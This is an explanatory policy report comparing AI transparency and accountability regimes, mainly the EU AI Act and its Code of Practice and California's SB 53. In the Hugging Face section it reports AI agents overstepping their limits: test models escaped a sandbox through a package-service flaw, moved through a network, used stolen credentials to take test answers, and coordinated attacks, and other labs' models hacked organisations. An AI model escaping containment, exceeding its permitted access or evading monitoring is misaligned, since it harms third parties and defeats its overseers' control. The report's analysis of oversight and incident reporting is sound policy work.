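# Transparency and Accountability Rules in National AI Safety Regimes, and How They Fit Different Regions

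## What transparency and accountability rules ask for

Transparency and accountability rules for AI set out what organisations that build or use AI systems must disclose, and to whom they answer when something goes wrong. Most such rules are only a few years old. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California followed in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first US state law on the most capable models. South Korea has a general AI statute, and many other governments have issued guidelines or strategies, or have bills before their legislatures.

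The usual reason for these rules is that companies know much more than governments about what their systems can do and how they fail. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, add that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious failures unless the law requires it.

A few terms recur in all of these regimes. The developer is the organisation that trains a model or builds a system; EU law calls it the provider. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, that uses an AI system in its own work. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

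### Publishing and answering

A transparency rule requires someone to give information about an AI system or its maker to the public, users, business customers or an authority. An accountability rule makes a named party answer to someone who can check its conduct and impose consequences. Lawmakers often treat transparency as a way to achieve accountability. Staff of the California Assembly, analysing an early version of SB 53, described its approach as "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Transparency does not automatically produce accountability, because either can exist without the other.

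A company can publish a great deal without being accountable to anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI released a 37-page report on a cyberattack that its own AI agents had carried out, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis of the same attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the outside analysis and had limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The reviewers could publish their findings about that week, but they had no power to widen the inquiry or impose penalties.

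A company can also answer to a regulator in secret. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to a state office, but the California Legislature exempted those reports from the state's public-records law, along with companies' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. Secrecy can be justified because a report may contain trade secrets or describe a security hole that others could exploit. It also limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, were able to raise many of the best questions about the 2026 attack only because the basic facts were public.

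Disclosure can go to four audiences, and each needs something different:

- The public gets documents that anyone can read. Under SB 53, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly, every developer of a sufficiently large model must publish at least a high-level transparency report.
- Users get a notice at the point where they meet the system or its output. OpenAI embeds hidden marks in content that its systems generate and runs a web page where a person can check for them.
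- Business customers get technical documentation, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has to know the model's limits. OpenAI's customers in the EU can request such documentation through a form.
- Authorities get information that companies may not want to make public. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires providers of the general-purpose models with the most serious risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

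A rule can serve one audience well without informing the other three. For example, a hidden mark in an image doesn't show a regulator how the developer tested the model, and a confidential incident report doesn't help the hospital that runs the same model.

### From disclosure to consequence

Information changes a company's conduct only if somebody acts on it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as an attempt to arrange this. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify the claims. Fully worked out, such an arrangement has six steps:

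1. The company assesses what serious harm its system could cause.
2. It tests the system for that harm.
3. It publishes the results or files them with an authority.
4. It reports incidents in which the system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.
5. An authority checks the company's account, with the power to see more than the company chose to show.
6. The authority or a court imposes a consequence if the company has broken the rules.

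If either the risk assessment or the tests are missing, every later step rests on guesswork. SB 53 prescribes no standard for either. According to the Assembly's analysis, developers must state whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive in rules of this type. If a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets the assessment's minimum content, a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

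Outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied, and the dispute was partly about the wording of the company's safety report. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating, so the public could read the report and the allegation but could not learn whether anyone with authority was checking.

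Checking AI developers takes both legal power and staff, and many public bodies lack one or the other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that almost every body assigned to evaluate AI models had no power to act on its findings. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, but the news site TNW counted 36 people in the unit that holds these powers.

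A report may also lead to no action. After OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission about a hijacked German wiki, TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the Commission had announced no enforcement step and that receiving a report does not require one. That may be sensible, because companies will report more freely if a report is not an admission of guilt. But when reports pile up in an agency with limited authority, as Arnold and Llerena warn, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

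### The attack on Hugging Face

Many of the measures that governments took or proposed in late 2026 respond to a single security breach at Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, had broken into its systems.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible for the intrusion. The company had been testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, to measure the models' full ability, and had confined the test to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models exploited a previously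 unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and then used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database. The agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

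The fuller reports of 26 August made the event look less like a freak accident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The local news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and around 700 of them joined the attack.

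California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four categories in its definition require actual injury, death or mass damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubted that the attack met all of those conditions. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena object that a company must already know whether deception or catastrophic risk was involved before it has to send the report, although the report is meant to help people find that out.

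European law was less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act did make the attack reportable, and notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office. But the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) found that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how that exemption applies once a model has left its test environment and damaged someone else's systems.

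On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general law, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

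By then, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, and Australia's prime minister had announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government Medicare statistics portal. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* gives the dates. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53.

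### Rules on models and rules on uses

The attack also showed the difference between rules on models and rules on use. Rules on models cover what a model can do, whoever is using it, such as a duty to test whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Rules on use cover what someone does with a system, such as a duty on employers to check a hiring tool for bias. The unreleased model had no customers at the time of the attack, so there was no use for the second kind of rule to cover.

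Schwab and colleagues illustrate the difference with sexual imagery of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce such images, and every product built on the model inherits the result. A ban on making or sharing the images applies only later, to each person who does so. In the paper's words, "enforcement waits on harm" because, in the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what a system is capable of by nearly four to one.

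The preference for use rules has a practical basis. A country with no frontier developer cannot license the companies that train the models, but it can regulate its own banks, hospitals and online platforms. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, concludes that such countries should concentrate on how organisations deploy AI. His case is strongest for harms that depend on context, such as a biased credit decision, and weaker for a capability built into the model, which a bank regulator will see only after someone has used it.

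### Training compute as a dividing line

A rule on AI models has to specify which models it covers. Lawmakers usually do this with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times 10^25. A computing cluster that performed 10^18 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 and a little over three years to reach 10^26.

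Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. The developer of a model between the two thresholds can therefore have extra duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

A compute threshold lets a developer work out its position before training ends, without waiting for a test or arguing with a regulator about how dangerous the model is. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what people care about. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Technical change has added to the problem, because a count that stopped at the main training run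 would miss gains from later training. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model showed that such training could produce strong reasoning.

The compute threshold also determines which countries have domestic developers to regulate. Based on outside estimates, Schwab and colleagues place both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below 10^26 operations. California's threshold could change, since the state's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on redefining which developers the law covers.

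### Law, guidance, pledges and bills

A law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce. Guidance describes good practice and carries no penalty for ignoring it, though Prabhakar and colleagues note that it can be more detailed than legislation. A strategy may direct public money without giving affected people any rights. Whoever makes a pledge can withdraw it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. After the Hugging Face attack, state lawmakers nonetheless asked for another pledge, an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

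A bill has no force until a legislature passes it and it completes any further steps the constitution requires. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security shut down frontier models, was still a bill when Sweezy (2026) described it in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, days after the attack became public.

These differences matter because much AI policy is not legally binding. Only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. Even a statute may be only weakly binding. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies.

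### Five questions for any regime

Regimes that differ this much in form become comparable if one puts the same five questions to each.

Disclosure rules may apply to every developer, only to developers above a compute threshold, or to those who deploy the system. A rule that covers only deployers leaves out a company that is still testing its model.

Rules may require disclosure of methods, test results, or actual failures. A statement of method is easier to write than the other two, and harder to check.

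A rule may require disclosure to any of the four audiences, and one that requires informing an authority may also forbid telling anyone else.

In a self-assessment, an organization checks its own system. In an independent evaluation, the evaluator neither built the system nor answers to its builder. That independence is hard to achieve when the developer commissions the review and sets its scope. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, are independent of developers, but most cannot compel them to cooperate.

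In the EU, the penalty for a breach grows with the company's turnover. California instead sets a fixed maximum, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at $1 million per violation of SB 53. Where the rules are guidelines or pledges, a company that breaks them may face only criticism in the press, or no consequence.

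## The European Union: documented duties enforced by a regulator

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without each parliament passing its own version. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages that now run to August 2028. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it together with national authorities, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models.

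The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of AI systems, sorted by the harm they could do. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and generating sexual images of people without their consent. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Chatbots and similar systems are in the third level and mostly need a notice. The Commission considers most AI systems to pose little or no risk, and few duties apply to them. General-purpose models have separate rules because one model can be used in products at every level.

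Much of this design comes from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer documents a product before selling it and a market surveillance authority can inspect it later and order it off the market. An AI safety component in a surgical robot is high-risk because EU safety law already covers the robot. Hiring and credit are on the list mainly to protect fundamental rights. The European Commission explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected applicant may never learn whether the rejection was unfair. The Act also serves the single market, since a company that meets one set of rules can sell in every member state. In *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), the Commission mentions the single market and innovation before the risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

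### Notices and labels for users

The duties that most people will notice are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's round-up, counts five:

- Providers of chatbots and other systems that deal directly with people must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate or alter content must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it.
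- Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people concerned.
- Deployers must label deepfakes.
- Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest.

The firm calls the second duty "particularly tricky". Providers whose systems were already on the market on 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with it. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, deepfakes and other synthetic output from before 2 August do not need to be labelled retroactively.

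The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, but they give many examples of what the rules do and don't cover. They also cover AI agents, including when an agent should disclose the person it is acting for. A separate code of practice sets out ways to mark and label content, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signing is voluntary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that signatories get a documented way to show compliance, but Article 50 applies whether or not an organisation signs.

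Three kinds of authority enforce these duties. The AI Office deals with systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, which face fines of up to €750,000, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI*. National authorities cover everything else, and many of them are not ready. Member states had to name an authority by August 2025. A Brussels news report found in November that 16 governments had missed the deadline, according to Mitk.am's Armenian reprint, *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made only a provisional choice. Sergey Lagodinsky,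 a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against them.

### Files, a register and a rights assessment for high-risk systems

A provider of a high-risk system will have to write technical documentation before it sells the system, keep it available for authorities, and give deployers instructions that explain what the system can do and where it fails. The technical documentation is not public. For most of the sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, the provider checks its own compliance.

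The public can consult an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, where entries in most cases include the instructions for deployers. An entry matters most when a company has exempted itself from the rules. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, and so is not high-risk, even though it is used in a sensitive area such as hiring. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register that conclusion. The Commission proposed deleting this duty in its 2025 package of amendments, the Omnibus. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), a group of civil society organisations welcomed the decision by both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, to restore the duty in their negotiating positions. But neither position required companies to register the countries where the system was on sale or their reason for exempting themselves. Without the reason, outsiders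 can see that a company has exempted its hiring tool but cannot check its reasoning.

Article 27 puts a duty on some deployers, mainly public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before they start using a high-risk system, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It has to state:

- how, how long and how often they will use the system
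- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and must update the assessment if the facts change.

The Commission is still preparing the template. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a bulletin from the Future of Life Institute, describes a draft that the AI Office wrote with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the finished template from 2 December 2027, when the duty begins.

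### General-purpose models

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's size. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for the businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The summary is meant to let authors, publishers and other rights holders see whether a company has used their work.

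These duties began in August 2025. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in its informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office told them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. Article 51 sets the 10^25 threshold for these models, but the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

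Article 55 leaves open what counts as adequate testing and how soon "without undue delay" is. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. While the code was still in draft, several of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had represented the Parliament and the Council, and their co-signatories urged her to reject any code that did not protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

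### The Code of Practice

The final Code is narrower. According to METR's July 2026 summary, its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

A signatory first writes a safety framework and shares it with the AI Office. The framework states how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible. The company must then follow the framework and set a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers and threats from inside the company, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

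Before the signatory puts a model on the EU market, it sends the AI Office a model report. In the report, it describes the model and its abilities, sets out the risk assessment and safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory must publish summaries of the framework and the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may redact them.

The company's own staff can do most of the testing, but the Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test each new frontier model, and to retest the most capable ones at least every six months. The company should give these evaluators enough access, information, computing power and time, and the Code recommends at least twenty working days before release. Where appropriate, the evaluators may also get access to a version of the model with few safeguards.

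A new model is exempt from external evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This saves an outside team from repeating weeks of work on a minor update. But the developer, which wants to release quickly, makes the comparison that determines whether outside review is needed. The AI Office can dispute the comparison, but only if it notices a problem.

When something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

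| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to someone's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

While an incident remains open, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must give the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective steps. The five-day category applies even if no one was hurt, so the Code as written covers a damaging break-in that California's law might not cover.

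OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. Signatories have a ready-made way to prove compliance, and the Commission knows in advance what documents to expect from them.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has had several powers over providers of general-purpose models.

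The Commission can demand documents and answers under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office obtain access to the model and evaluate it. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal.

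Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, or 15% of turnover, although the Commission must take account of the size of smaller firms. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation.

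The AI Office can get leads without relying on the provider. Businesses that build on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider, and the Office runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The new powers soon faced a difficult test. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Financial Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

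The requests of 29 August included a set on safety, separate from the questions about training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. She later said in a speech to the Scientific Panel that the requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

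In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies over the hacks. According to a summary of that report in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the questions were sent because the Commission still lacked the full picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents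 were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and which models were involved. Uuk adds that it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), by the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal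 proceedings or fines by then.

If the Commission opens a case, much of the argument will be about the exemption for research and testing. Some lawyers think the exemption means that the Act does not cover models that are not yet on the market, so an accident during testing would fall outside the law. A Commission official gave a different interpretation in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model has left the test environment and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

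The lawyers' reading of the exemption is plainer. A model that escapes from a test has not been offered to anyone, and product-safety law normally applies when a product is "placed on the market". The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because under the lawyers' reading a company's duties would be weakest while it was testing its most dangerous models. The courts have not yet had to choose between the two readings.

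### What the Omnibus delayed

The rules on high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

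The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. It gave the AI Office more power over AI systems built on general-purpose models.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies write the detailed specifications. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Without them, a small maker of hiring software would have had to guess at the details, and perhaps redo the work when the standards came out.

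*À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, answers that the Act already had a remedy, since Article 41 allowed the Commission to adopt provisional "common specifications" where standards were missing. This is a good argument that the Commission could have avoided the delay by starting early, but a weaker one that companies would have been ready in August 2026 without standards or specifications. CeSIA also fears that the postponement will encourage more requests to loosen the rules.

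In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, experts and organisations also complained that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make, and that the Commission had not followed basic democratic procedures. In April, some thirty digital-rights organisations warned that the changes under negotiation could call "fundamental elements" of the Act into question, according to Agence Europe's *Thirty European organisations call for Annex I of AI Act*.

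In November, 59 European founders and scientists, including the heads of AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL and the researcher Yann LeCun, called for "binding cuts to red tape" that build on the Omnibus, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). But most of their letter was about money. They argued that Europe competes with a fraction of the capital and computing power of the United States and China, and postponing duties on hiring software will not increase either.

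The delay disadvantages people who are subject to these systems. Until December 2027, a bank can use AI to score loan applicants without a fundamental rights impact assessment, and its supplier does not need to have written the technical file. EU data-protection and anti-discrimination law still applies, but applicants who want to rely on it will have less evidence.

### How far companies vouch for themselves

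Another criticism concerns the rules already in force. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the letter argues that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

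The Commission depends on developers both to report which models pass the threshold and to carry out much of the Code. The developer knows how much computing power it used and must tell the Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations. Under the Code, the developer also writes the framework, decides what risk is acceptable, runs most of the tests and judges whether a new model resembles an old one.

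Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that even with full access to a company's files, the AI Office would be checking the company against criteria it had largely set itself. Somebody decided what "safe" meant, which evaluation was conclusive and when to stop testing, but the Act doesn't require companies to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

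The usual defence of self-assessment is that only the developer knows enough to write the first assessment, and that the Act gives the regulator ways to check it. The AI Office can demand the underlying documents, run its own tests and fine a company that misleads it. It can also get information from external evaluators, business customers and whistleblowers. Tax law is similarly binding even though companies file their own returns.

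But tax offices have many auditors and long experience of what a false return looks like. The AI Office has held its powers only since August and is still recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A declaration is also no help if the company does not know what its agents have done, and, as Virkkunen remarked, the Commission in some cases learned where to look from the press.

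To close the gap, Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. The open letter also asks the Commission to follow up its requests for information with its full powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and calls for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada proposed. By early December, the Commission had used only the first of its powers, the request for information, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

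## The United States: state disclosure laws and a reluctant federal government

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but three states have passed laws on them. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI and has asked the leading developers to cooperate voluntarily.

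### Who has to comply with SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. None of these provisions is in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026).

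The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving work out of the main training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

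SB 53 may cover very few developers. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish their training compute, so the public cannot easily confirm which developers the law covers.

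### What developers publish and what they file

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be capable of causing a catastrophe, how it addresses that risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight.

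Both deaths and serious injuries count toward the law's threshold of 50 victims for a catastrophic risk, and all the harm must come from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

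Companies must review their frameworks every year. They may weaken their commitments, but they must publish any materially changed framework, along with their reasons for the change, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Any developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

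Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. A summary might cover the risk of an event like the Hugging Face attack.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers.

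SB 53 also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger could therefore be unprotected. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

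According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Attorney General enforces the law, and penalties rise with the severity of the offence, up to $1 million. A single maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

### "Trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the approach that became known as "trust but verify". The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026, explains the problem it was meant to solve. Lawmakers who act before they understand a fast-moving technology may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they know now, so that later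 laws can be based on better evidence.

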